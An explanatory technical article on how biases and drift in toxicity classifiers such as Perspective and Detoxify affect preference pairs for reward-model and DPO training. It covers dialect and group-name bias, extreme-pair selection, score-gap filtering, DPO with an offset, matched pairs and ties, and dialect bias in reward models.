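Cutting a text short can also raise its toxicity score. Welbl and colleagues noticed that a cut in the middle of a word can leave "ass" at the end, which a classifier can score as toxic. In their tests, the scores tended to match human ratings better when the samples were longer.

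### Errors in both directions

*Lost in Moderation* tested Perspective and four other commercial services with about five million queries. All five missed too much implicit hate, which uses coded or indirect language instead of slurs, such as a statement tying people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. They also flagged too many harmless texts that used reclaimed slurs, argued against hate or were about Black, Jewish, Muslim or LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

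Sabadin and colleagues measured both kinds of error on the same public test sentences. Some of the harmless English sentences quoted hate to oppose it, mentioned a group neutrally, swore in a friendly way or reclaimed a slur. The hateful ones contained no slurs, swearwords or explicit insults. The last column gives the chance that a system scores a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one.

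| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Implicit hate missed | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |

The last column matters most for ranking responses. If one candidate is implicitly hateful and the other is a harmless lookalike, the toxicity classifier would prefer the hateful one almost half the time. PolyGuard flags more harmless sentences than any other model, but it would prefer the hateful candidate about 13% of the time, because a ranking depends on the order of the scores and not on a threshold. Newer guard models are clearly better at this than the toxicity classifier, but they still fall short of individual native speakers, whose accuracy on the same sentences, averaged over the hateful and the harmless ones, was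 99%.

These sentences are deliberately hard, so error rates on everyday text should be lower. The guard models were also used outside their intended purpose, which is to judge requests to a chatbot. All three researchers have ties to a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour, so they have a commercial interest in arguing that current systems rely too much on vocabulary. They used public test sentences and released their code, so others can check the figures.

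### German, Hindi and other languages

Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective scored German far too high. German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines had a median score of 0.132, compared with 0.012 for the same tweets machine-translated into English. Translation might have softened the language, so the researchers also translated Italian tweets into both German and English, and got similar results. A moderator who removed tweets above a fixed score would have removed, on average, more than four times as many in German as in English, and ten times as many at a threshold of 0.7. Even summaries of Wikipedia articles scored higher in German.

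If Perspective raised every German text's score by the same amount, the ranking of German responses wouldn't change. But the German scores also bunched together, and more than a tenth of them fell on a few values, repeated exactly to eight decimal places. Nogara and colleagues suspect a fault in the model, though they couldn't inspect it. When two responses get the same score, something unrelated to toxicity, such as their order in a file, has to decide which ranks higher.

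Perspective can also score toxic text too low, as it did in Hindi. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) compared scores for the same short sentence containing either an English obscenity or its Hindi equivalent in Latin letters. The sentence scored 0.97 with the English word and 0.10 with the Hindi one. A response that abused the user in Hindi could therefore easily be labeled as the preferred response.

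Perspective also scored "You are a Tamilian!" at 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" at 0.17, another case of a group's name raising the score. To check for such errors more widely, Ghosh and colleagues asked people in several countries to rate words that were common in tweets Perspective scored as toxic. On average, Indian raters found the words that raised Perspective's scores, such as "muslim" and "feminist", no more offensive than words that barely affected the scores.

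Other classifiers have trouble across languages too. The toxicity classifier in Sabadin and colleagues' test typically gave harmless sentences a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, which was not among its listed training languages. Preference labels based on these scores would usually favor a French response over a Portuguese one, regardless of content.

### Scores that change without notice

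Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without version numbers or a full list of changes. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis et al., 2023) measured the effect on the sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts. The number that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 in the original scores, collected by September 2020, to 11,676 when the researchers rescored the openings in February 2023. The paper reports a 49% fall, though these counts give 46%. About 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

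Many of the largest score changes look like improvements. "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. An opening with an obvious obscenity rose from 0.11 to 0.89. But improving the classifier doesn't correct existing preference pairs. A sentence about the football club that a developer rejected in 2020 would still be marked "rejected" today.

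The changes also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark, had scored 37 language models, each at the time it was added. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs when the benchmark was only about six months old. They found 24 changes in the ranking by share of toxic outputs, although only 13 models' own figures had changed. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place because its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

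Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore all the texts they compare and to record the date. Developers who add new candidates to an old collection should do the same, because otherwise a response may win only because a different version of the classifier scored it. Rescoring with Perspective will be impossible once it closes. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a fixed point of comparison, but developers can't use them to score new responses.

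### High scores after detoxification

Welbl and colleagues studied what a high score means once a model has become much less toxic. They tried three ways to reduce toxicity in a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, alone and in combination: removing training documents with high Perspective scores, steering the model away from toxic text during generation, and filtering its output with a second classifier. The filter sampled up to four continuations and kept the first that scored below 0.01 or, if none did, the one with the lowest score. This is close to how extreme-pair selection picks the chosen response.

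On non-toxic prompts, the filter alone cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation among 25, as measured by Perspective, from 44% to 5%.

At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations per version of the model. On average, their toxicity ratings fell along with the scores, so the improvement was real. But among the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied. After the strongest interventions, most of these were false positives. For the model trained on the most heavily filtered documents, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

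False alarms come to make up most of a classifier's flags partly because there is less real toxicity left to find. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 200 of 1,000 texts are toxic, it flags 180 toxic texts and 16 harmless ones, so 8% of its flags are wrong. If only 10 are toxic, the same classifier flags 9 toxic texts and about 20 harmless ones, so 69% are wrong. A developer who keeps training against it after the first large improvement may mostly be teaching the model to avoid harmless text.

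Human ratings also differed from Perspective's scores on dialect. After the heaviest filtering of the training documents, Perspective scored at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of prompts in AAE and 14% of prompts in white-aligned English. People gave the continuations average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no clear difference between the dialects. With 100 samples per dialect, this test could easily have missed a small gap, but it doesn't support the large gap in Perspective's scores.

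### Grading with the classifier that chose the pairs

Only the human ratings revealed these false alarms. If a developer uses the same classifier to choose the pairs and to grade the trained model, as Wehner and Fritz did, its errors are hard to see. A simple way to write the score is $s=h+b$, where $h$ is how toxic people would find the response and $b$ is the classifier's error. Training then changes the average score by

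$$\Delta s=\Delta h+\Delta b$$

A fall of 0.12 in the toxicity score could mean that the responses have become that much less toxic, or that the model has stopped writing in a dialect, or mentioning a group, that the classifier wrongly penalises. The score is the same either way, and a model that has learned the classifier's mistakes more thoroughly may even score better.

Welbl and colleagues filtered the output with a different classifier to avoid using Perspective both to select text and to score it. They did use Perspective to filter the training documents, because it most closely matched the final test, so that part of their automatic evaluation was circular.

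Hartmann and colleagues find the same circularity throughout the field. Researchers used Perspective to label training data, to label the benchmarks on which they tested the resulting models, and to grade the models' output. RealToxicityPrompts, for example, used Perspective's scores to select its sentences, to sort the prompts into toxic and non-toxic, and to grade what models wrote next.

A second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Detoxify depends on Jigsaw's definition and labels just as Perspective does, so a model could get low toxicity scores from both because of the same error. Human raters who read a sample of the responses are a better check, provided some of them know the dialects and groups in question.

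### The score as one signal among several

The score still has some use. Welbl and colleagues call automatic scoring a low-cost first indication of toxicity, and their human ratings support this for large differences. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their review concentrates on known failures and may neglect cases where Perspective worked well. Jigsaw published more about Perspective than its competitors did about their tools, so Perspective's faults are unusually well documented. Hartmann and colleagues also cite a test on everyday tweets in which Perspective detected hate speech poorly, but still better than academic models did.

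Defenders can therefore keep the score for the narrow question it answers and get the rest from elsewhere. In the bleach example, suppose that a second judge, such as a language model with a written policy, gives each response a grade $u$ from 0 to 1 for safety and usefulness. It gives B and C 1, the refusal 0.3 and the dangerous advice 0. The developer then ranks the responses by

$$R=u-\lambda s$$

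where $\lambda$ sets how much toxicity counts. With $\lambda=0.5$, C gets 0.77, B 0.63, D 0.29 and A −0.01. This is the order that most people would probably choose, and the toxicity score has contributed to it by putting the civil warning above the rude one. The weight matters, though. If $\lambda$ is above about 1.4, the dangerous advice again ranks above the rude warning.

A developer could also use the score only to discard extreme cases, such as responses above 0.9, and let the second judge choose among the rest. All four answers about bleach would pass that filter. With either approach, the second judge still has to read nearly every response.

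## What happens when the most and least toxic responses form the pair

Many developers use extreme-pair selection with the toxicity score alone, without a second judge. The highest-scoring response may be the most toxic one or a harmless one that the classifier has misjudged. Which is more likely depends on how much the candidates actually differ in toxicity.

### A calculation with one marked response

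The classifier's error has a consistent part and a random part, so the score can be written as

$$s=t+b\,g+e$$

$t$ is how toxic the response really is. The indicator $g$ is 1 if the response contains a surface marker, such as a dialect spelling or the name of a group, and 0 otherwise. The bias $b$ is how much the marker adds to the score, and $e$ is random noise.

As an illustration, suppose that exactly one of $n$ candidates carries the marker and that it is no more toxic than the others on average. Suppose also that, apart from the marker, the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that $b$ is half of $\sigma$. Real toxicity scores aren't normally distributed because they cluster near zero, but $s$ can stand for any increasing function of the classifier's output, since such a function doesn't change the ranking.

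With two candidates, the marked response becomes the rejected one if its score is higher. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, so the probability is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)=\Phi(0.354)\approx 0.64$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With more candidates, the marked response has to beat all the others to be rejected, or score below all of them to be chosen. Measured in units of $\sigma$, the two probabilities are

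$$P_{\text{rej}}=\int\phi(x-b)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}dx,\qquad P_{\text{cho}}=\int\phi(x-b)\,\big(1-\Phi(x)\big)^{n-1}dx$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density. Often neither happens, and the procedure discards the marked response.

| Candidates | Prompts where the marked response enters the pair | Share of those pairs where it is the rejected one | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 44% | 76% | 1.17 |
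| 16 | 16% | 85% | 1.77 |

The last column shows the amount $w$ that a reward model would learn to subtract from the reward of every marked response if the marker were its only input. Under Bradley–Terry, the predicted probability that the marked response loses is $\sigma(w)$, where $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the sigmoid function. The training loss is lowest when this probability matches the observed share $p$, which gives $w=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A real reward model processes the whole response and can learn about insults too, so these figures show the effect of the marker alone.

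A simple approximation reproduces the column almost exactly:

$$w\approx 2\,\frac{b}{\sigma}\,m_n$$

The number $m_n$ is the average highest value among $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.77 for 16. The learned penalty therefore grows in proportion to the bias, but less than proportionally with the number of candidates.

A bias of half a standard deviation is modest for a prompt like the one about the library, whose five scores had a standard deviation of about 0.004. The spelling "Cant fuhgit you" raised Perspective's score by 0.20, about 50 times that standard deviation.

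### Why extremes don't filter out the bias

Picking extremes also makes the preference labels more accurate, as the calculation shows. If half of the variance in the scores comes from real differences in toxicity and the rest from noise, the rejected response is actually the more toxic one in 75% of pairs with two candidates, about 92% with five, and 99% with 16. Accuracy rises because the responses at the two ends are further apart, so noise is less likely to have reversed their order.

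The same mechanism makes the bias more consistent. On average, the rejected response scores $2m_n\sigma$ higher than the chosen one. Each component of the score contributes to this gap in proportion to its share of the variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[t_r-t_c]\approx\frac{\operatorname{Var}(t)}{\sigma^2}\,2m_n\sigma,\qquad \mathbb{E}[b(g_r-g_c)]\approx\frac{b^2\operatorname{Var}(g)}{\sigma^2}\,2m_n\sigma$$

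In these two formulas, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the whole score, and the subscripts $r$ and $c$ stand for rejected and chosen. Going from two candidates to 16 roughly triples both gaps. Dividing one gap by the other cancels $m_n$, so the ratio of real signal to bias does not depend on how many responses the developer samples, provided the share of marked responses stays the same.

The spread of real toxicity among the candidates does change the outcome. If real differences make the scores five times as spread out and $b$ stays the same, the marked response is rejected in only 53% of the pairs that include it when there are two candidates, 56% when there are five and 59% when there are 16. Responses with insults and threats then fill the top of the toxicity ranking, so a small penalty for dialect seldom decides which response ranks highest. Extra noise in the scores would reduce the bias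 in the labels just as much, but it would also make them mostly random.

Pairing the most and least toxic responses therefore gives good labels for prompts that produce both abusive and courteous responses, but when every candidate is courteous, the labels mostly reflect bias and noise.

### How often the candidates barely differ

The second kind of prompt is common in practice. *Preference learning in shades of gray* used Detoxify to score a sample of chosen and rejected responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Most scores in both groups were close to zero, so most pairs must be nearly tied. Somewhat more of the rejected responses scored far above the rest.

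The texts in that dataset average about 950 characters, which is longer than most of the replies and suggests that the researchers scored whole conversations. If they did, the two texts in a pair shared most of their words, and scores for the final replies alone would differ more than the plot shows. The result is good evidence that obvious toxicity is rare in this dataset, but weaker evidence about how close the replies are in toxicity.

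In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user asks for pranks to play on "a nerd at school". The chosen reply suggests tricking a gullible person into handing over a wallet or phone, and the rejected one suggests filling the student's locker with dog poop. Both are bad advice and neither insults the user, so a toxicity classifier has little besides the word "poop" to distinguish them.

Small differences in score can still be useful. When the same researchers added a toxicity score to a reward model whose only other input was text, the model's agreement with the annotators rose from 72% to 78% of pairs. None of the other three features they tried produced as large a gain. The gain may have come mainly from the few pairs with one clearly toxic response, because the score is most informative for those pairs.

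Newer chatbots should produce candidates whose toxicity scores differ even less. Wehner and Fritz's model, which had no alignment training, gave a toxic response to only 23% of abusive comments. With five samples per comment at that rate, at least 27% of comments ($0.77^5$) would have no toxic candidate, and probably more, because some comments provoke toxic responses much more often than others. For a model that gives a toxic response 1% of the time, the figure would be at least 95%.

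### Samples from one model and replies from people

A marker affects the ranking only if some candidates for a prompt contain it and others don't. When all of them contain it, $b$ raises every score equally, so the ranking stays the same.

If each of five responses independently carries a marker with probability $q$, the chance that the set is mixed is

$$1-q^5-(1-q)^5$$

This is about 5% for $q=0.01$ and 67% for $q=0.2$. For dialect, samples from one model are likely to be closer to the first figure, since language models tend to answer in standard English even after a passage in AAE. Group names can still vary between samples, for example when one response to a question about history mentions Muslims and another doesn't.

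Replies by different people vary more. Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, collected about 400,000 comments on 80,000 Reddit posts from 14,000 communities. They used Reddit's votes as their training signal, but a developer could instead rank the comments with a toxicity classifier. The average post has five comments, as many candidates as Wehner and Fritz sampled, but these may come from five people who write differently.

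People also differ more in how rude they are, which widens the spread in real toxicity and weakens the bias. In a thread with two insults and three polite replies, one of the insults will probably be rejected, whatever dialect the other replies use. The risk is greatest in a friendly thread with mixed dialects, where people write differently but are equally polite. A thread in which everyone writes in AAE is safer, because every reply contains the marker.

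A developer can measure the problem without knowing $b$. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how often somebody could guess which response was chosen by looking at a single feature:

$$\text{Acc}=\frac12+\frac12\,\big|p_c-p_r\big|$$

Here $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the shares of chosen and rejected responses that have the feature. A value of 0.5 means the feature does not help predict which response was chosen. For the marked response in the first table, the formula gives 64% with two candidates, 62% with five and 56% with 16. The figure falls because the marked response enters fewer pairs, even though it is rejected more consistently when it does. Looking only at the overall figure could therefore make a strong penalty on a rare dialect seem harmless.

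Curci and colleagues add that opposite biases can cancel out overall and still be strong within each subject. Suppose a group's name occurs mostly in rejected responses about religion and mostly in chosen ones about football. The name may look neutral on average across all prompts, but a model that recognises the subject can learn both biases.

If a model wrote every chosen response and people wrote every rejected one, any difference in style between the two sources also predicts the label. If a marker appears in 1% of the model's responses and 20% of the people's, the formula gives about 60%, even if the toxicity classifier has no bias. The pipeline in *Patching LLM Like Software* has a milder form of this weakness because its chosen responses always come from the detoxified version of the model.

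Curci and colleagues tested a similar design, in which a larger model always wrote the chosen response and a smaller one the rejected response. Training a small model on the original data, in which a language-model judge ranked responses by many models, raised its average score across four benchmarks by 4.8 percentage points. When a single pair of models wrote all the responses, the average fell by 0.1 points. Using more models recovered part of the lost improvement, even without a judge. The benchmarks tested mathematics, truthfulness and following instructions, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about toxicity, but the formula applies to any feature of a text.

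### Experiments with the best and worst responses

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence for picking extremes. The researchers trained a preference model on half of a set of human comparisons and used it to rank 64 new responses to each remaining prompt. They then trained a reward model on the human comparisons plus an equal number of pairs made from the best and worst responses.

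The reward model's accuracy on held-out human judgments rose by up to about 2.3%, while doubling the amount of human data typically adds about 1%. The benefit depended on having many candidate responses. With only two, the new pairs made the reward model worse, because the preference model had to label every pair, including the close ones. GPT-4's agreement with the labels rose with the number of candidates and eventually exceeded its agreement with the human comparisons that annotators had been most confident about.

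This fits the calculation for candidates that really differ. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering questions, where 64 samples usually include both good and poor responses. The preference model was also trained on comparisons of responses to the same kinds of prompts, while a toxicity classifier is trained on reader comments.

Pace and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If the preference model's probability is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ for any pair, then with enough candidates the label on the best-against-worst pair is correct with probability at least

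$$1-2\varepsilon$$

The 1 in this bound comes from assuming that there is a pair of responses about which almost everyone would agree. If even the two most different candidates would split people 55 to 45, the same proof gives only $0.55-2\varepsilon$, which is 0.35 for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and too low to be a useful guarantee. This second case is more relevant for a chatbot that hardly ever says anything toxic.

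The paper warns that a very large number of candidates could lead the procedure to select the preference model's mistakes, but the researchers, who used the pairs to train reward models, saw no sign of this with up to 64 candidates. In a later study of DPO, using more candidates did cause harm.

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) drew between five and 200 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and trained four language models on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. As the number of responses grew, the trained models generally stopped improving or got worse. To test other ways of forming pairs, the team picked seven of 200 responses to each prompt: the best, the worst, and those scoring closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then trained each model 21 times, once for each kind of pair these seven responses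 can form.

The best results came from rejecting the response about two standard deviations below the mean instead of the very worst one. For one version of Llama 3, choosing the response two standard deviations above the mean and rejecting the one two below it gave a win rate of 48.2% on a standard test of chatbot answers, about three percentage points higher than using the best and worst responses. Pairs with a small gap did badly, with a win rate of 34.6% when the rejected response was one standard deviation above the mean and the chosen one was two above it. Training on the best and worst responses produced the lowest training loss, which suggests that these pairs were too easy and the models overfitted to them.

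As a simplified rule, Xiao and colleagues recommend choosing the best of all the responses and rejecting the worst of five picked at random. With 400 responses per prompt, this gave a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for pairing the best and worst of all 400. For toxicity, a developer would choose the least toxic of all the responses and reject the most toxic of five picked at random.

This probably avoids some of the oddest responses, but it does little to reduce bias. In the illustrative calculation with 16 candidates, the marked response is the rejected one in about 82% of pairs, down from 85%. Xiao and colleagues say that their method assumes a strong reward model, and that inaccuracies in it can bias the results.

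### Requiring a minimum gap

Dropping pairs with close scores, an obvious remedy, can make the bias worse if the bias shifts scores by only a small amount compared with their usual spread. For example, if two candidates have equal spread, one of them is marked, and only pairs at least two standard deviations apart are kept, the marked response is rejected in 79% of pairs instead of 64%. This happens because the bias makes the marked response more likely to exceed the other's score by the required margin, and makes the reverse less likely.

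The rule helps only by removing prompts whose candidates barely differ. As another illustration, suppose the candidates barely differ in nine of ten prompts, where $\sigma=1$, and real differences make the spread five times as wide in the rest. The marker again adds 0.5.

| Minimum gap | Pairs left | Share where the marked response is the rejected one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 63% |
| 2 | 24% | 71% |
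| 4 | 6% | 58% |

A minimum gap of 2 still leaves many pairs from the flat prompts, and the marked response is the rejected one in most of them. Raising the minimum to 4 removes nearly all of these pairs, along with 94% of the data. Developers therefore need to know how widely scores vary on harmless prompts before they set a threshold.

No sensible threshold removes a large bias. *Patching LLM Like Software* uses a minimum difference of 0.3, which would exclude a pair that differs only by the 0.20 for "Cant fuhgit you". But Detoxify's original version scored that sentence 0.73 higher than "I can't forget you", so that pair would look like one of the clearest in the collection.

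Published experiments on score gaps mostly measure the general quality of answers. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum gap from one point to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but the trained model's win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. This suggests that a developer can discard many close pairs with little effect on the win rate, though the researchers didn't test training without a minimum gap. They also warn that a large gap shifts the chosen responses towards those written by a stronger "teacher" model. In a pool of replies written by people and models, the same effect could leave mostly pairs in which the model's reply is chosen and the person's is rejected.

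*AIR* (2025) found that the level of the scores matters as well as the gap between them. Pairs rated 9 and 7 for quality gave better results than pairs rated 3 and 1. If this carries over to toxicity, a pair scoring 0.05 and 0.35 might be better for training than one scoring 0.60 and 0.90, where even the chosen response is probably rude.

In *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025) measured the gap differently. They kept the pairs in which the model, before training, assigned one response a much higher probability than the other, after adjusting for length. With 30% to 50% of the data, two of the three models tested improved by 0.1 to 0.4 points on a ten-point test of conversation. No single threshold worked best for every model.

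This filter could backfire in a collection with mixed dialects. A model that favours standard English will likely assign a lower probability to a reply in AAE than to the same reply in standard English. The filter would then keep only the pairs whose responses differ in dialect.

### DPO with an offset

Instead of dropping close pairs, a developer can give them less weight. The DPO loss asks only that the chosen response gain on the rejected one, and Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, add a term for how far apart the two should be:

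$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_c)-\hat r(y_r)-\Delta\big),\qquad \Delta=\alpha\, f\big(\text{difference in score}\big)$$

Here $\hat r(y)=\beta\log\rho(y)$ is the reward implied by the model's own probabilities, $f$ is an increasing function, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the offset. With $\alpha=0$, this is ordinary DPO.

In their main experiments, $f$ is the logarithm and $\alpha$ is 1. If the scores are probabilities, their difference $d$ is below 1, so its logarithm is negative. At the start of training both implied rewards are zero, and the strength of the push on a pair is

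$$\sigma(\log d)=\frac{d}{1+d}$$

With the offset, the push is about 0.01 for the two library replies ($d=0.01$) and 0.48 for the pair with a string of insults ($d=0.93$), so the pair with insults counts almost 50 times as much. Ordinary DPO gives both pairs a push of 0.5.

Amini and colleagues tested DPO with an offset on toxicity. They took 10,000 sentence openings with toxicity scores above 0.3, had a 2.7-billion-parameter model continue each one twice, and used a hate-speech classifier to compare the continuations. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, ordinary DPO barely reduced toxicity, while the offset version cut it by almost half. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods' results were much closer. The offset seems most useful when data are scarce, perhaps because a few clear pairs then have to outweigh many close ones.

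An offset depends on the size of the score gap as well as the order, so it also strengthens a large bias. The "Cant fuhgit you" pair, with a gap of 0.73 under Detoxify, would get almost as strong a push as the insult. An offset doesn't necessarily reduce a small bias either. In the mix of prompts from the last table, weighting each pair by its gap puts 65% of the weight on pairs in which the marked response loses, compared with 63% under equal weighting. Amini and colleagues warn that a reward function can inherit biases from its training data and that fine-tuning can then pass them on to the language model.

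### Matching the two responses

Matching goes after the bias itself. The difference between the scores of the rejected and chosen responses is

$$s_r-s_c=(t_r-t_c)+b\,(g_r-g_c)+(e_r-e_c)$$

If both responses carry the marker, or neither does, the middle term is zero whatever the size of $b$. The developer therefore has to recognise the marker but doesn't have to estimate the bias. With human-written replies, the developer can sort the replies to each post by dialect, then pair the least and most toxic within each dialect. Replies to one post usually share a topic, but they may still need matching on whether they name a group. Developers can also match on length, as LLM-jp-4's developers roughly did.

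Matching leaves fewer candidates for each pair. Under the earlier assumption that half of the variance is real, going from five candidates to two lowers the share of correct labels from about 92% to 75%. Also requiring a minimum score gap within matched pairs would recover some of this accuracy but discard even more data.

An easier option is to remove every marked response, but then the model has no examples of abuse in AAE to learn from. Sorting also depends on a tool that can identify the dialect, and the dictionary Resende and colleagues used identified it poorly. Even perfect matching wouldn't help if the classifier can't distinguish friendly AAE replies from hostile ones, because it would then rank the AAE group almost at random.

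Developers can also use pairs that match in content and differ only in the marker. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, call such pairs ties. "I can't forget you" and "Cant fuhgit you" would make one. The training data include a tie with either sentence as the chosen one, equally often. If $m$ is the difference between the rewards that the model implies for the two sentences, the average loss is

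$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

This is about 1.13 when $m$ is 2 and falls to its lowest value, 0.69, when $m$ is zero. Training on ties therefore pushes the model to treat the two spellings alike, even if other pairs have taught it to prefer one. Moya and colleagues point out that collecting more ordinary pairs from the same source doesn't do this, because the new pairs contain the same false link. They also show that a tie teaches the model nothing if its two responses already get equal rewards, so one of their methods picks the ties with the largest difference in reward. With fewer ties, this method worked about as well as random selection.

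Some ways of making ties are unsafe for training a reward model to judge toxicity. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) pairs two answers to one question with an unrelated question and labels them equal, since neither answers it. That works for qualities such as relevance or detail, but an insult is still an insult after an unrelated question. A tie between an insulting answer and a polite one would teach the reward model that insults don't matter. A developer could use the method only when both answers are harmless.

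Rewriting a response is safer, provided that the new version says the same thing. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used a language model to exaggerate one feature of an answer, such as its jargon, while keeping the length about the same, and then collected human judgments on 100 rewritten pairs for each feature. When the rewrite changes the dialect, the judges should include people who speak it. A clumsy imitation of AAE could differ from the original in meaning or tone as well as in dialect, and labelling the two as equal would then add an error to the data.

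## Whether the bias reaches reward models and trained models

If a toxicity classifier marks down a harmless dialect or group name, the calculation for extreme pairs predicts that the reward model will learn to do the same. This is hard to check on real models. Most published tests use finished models trained on a mix of human votes, language-model judgements and safety data, so a bias in these models could have several sources.

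### GPT-2 after detoxification

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, used four methods to make GPT-2 medium less toxic, all of which relied on the labels in Jigsaw's Civil Comments. The simplest was to fine-tune the model on non-toxic comments. PPLM used a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's hidden state during generation, and GeDi mixed in the predictions of a second, smaller language model. The fourth, a filter, drew ten continuations and returned the one with the lowest toxicity score, which is also how extreme-pair selection picks the chosen response.

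The researchers then measured how well the altered models predicted harmless tweets, using perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th of the text's $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words), and $p$ is the probability the model assigns to it given the tokens before it. If perplexity doubles, the geometric mean of these probabilities halves.

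PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The gap between AAE and white-aligned English grew as detoxification got stronger. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE tweets as on white-aligned versions of the same tweets. GeDi at a strong setting raised that ratio to almost 400.

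The filter has no perplexity result because it leaves the model itself unchanged, but a second test, with human readers, included it. Xu and colleagues gave each system the first half of 50 AAE tweets and 50 white-aligned ones, and crowd workers compared the continuations with those of the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but they also tended to make the continuations worse, and more so after AAE prompts, where the models often changed the subject. In one example, the model with the filter continued "I told him I may be a virgin" with "so I'll pass". It continued the AAE version of the tweet, which ended "I told him I might be a Virgin", with "in heaven".

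Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to false links between toxicity and minority language in the labelled comments. That is plausible, but they didn't train a version on corrected labels to check. GPT-2 already predicted AAE poorly, and the training comments came from news sites while the test texts came from Twitter. Almost any further training or steering might therefore have done more damage to AAE, which the model knew less well. However, they used Perspective to remove toxic tweets from the set of tweets containing group names. This probably also removed the harmless tweets that classifiers misjudge most badly, so the test may understate the damage.

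Only the fine-tuning changed the model's weights, and the other three methods worked while it generated text. The experiment is therefore good evidence that detoxification with these labels can harm AAE speakers, but weaker evidence that bias in preference pairs would end up in a model's weights. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, so the effects may differ in size in newer models.

### Dialect in reward models

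Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 public reward models. They started from RewardBench, a benchmark in which a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher. Removing the programming questions left 1,843 examples. They used software to convert each prompt and both responses into AAE, with ten rules for grammar and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation.

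All 17 models were less accurate on the AAE versions, by an average of 4 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred a response that gave out a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The researchers also compared scores for the same text in AAE and mainstream English, and tested which variety the models preferred in answers to AAE prompts.

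| Test | Source of the paired texts | Result for the 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better response | Software | All less accurate in AAE, 12 significantly |
| Score the same text in both varieties | Software | All 17 score mainstream English higher |
| Score the same text in both varieties | People | 6 score mainstream English higher, 9 score AAE higher, 2 show no clear difference |
| Answer a prompt in AAE | Software | All 17 score an answer in mainstream English higher |

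The third row undermines the simplest reading of the other rows, because its scores consistently favoured mainstream English only when the texts were software translations. In those texts, the average score was 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations higher for mainstream English. In texts written by people, the gap ranged from 0.34 standard deviations in favour of mainstream English to 0.65 in favour of AAE.

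The translation software may explain much of the contrast. AAE-speaking linguistics students rated output from the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. The rules can produce spellings such as "uploat" for "upload". A reward model that gives lower scores to any odd spelling would do so for most of these texts, even if it had no bias against AAE as people write it. The tests of accuracy and of answers to AAE prompts used only software translations, so the same doubt applies to them.

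Most of the human-written pairs are tweets, which don't answer a prompt, so Mire and colleagues left the prompt empty. They don't know how this affects the scores. Most of the pairs also began as AAE tweets that people then rewrote in mainstream English, so in these pairs any awkwardness from translation could lower the mainstream English scores. The researchers used a dialect detector to rate how strongly each text resembled AAE. Nine models gave lower scores to texts that resembled it more, and eight gave them higher scores.

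Dialect changes the scores of most reward models, but in natural text the direction depends on the model, so the evidence doesn't show a general bias against AAE. To learn how dialect affects a particular reward model, a developer has to test it, preferably on replies that AAE speakers wrote to real prompts.

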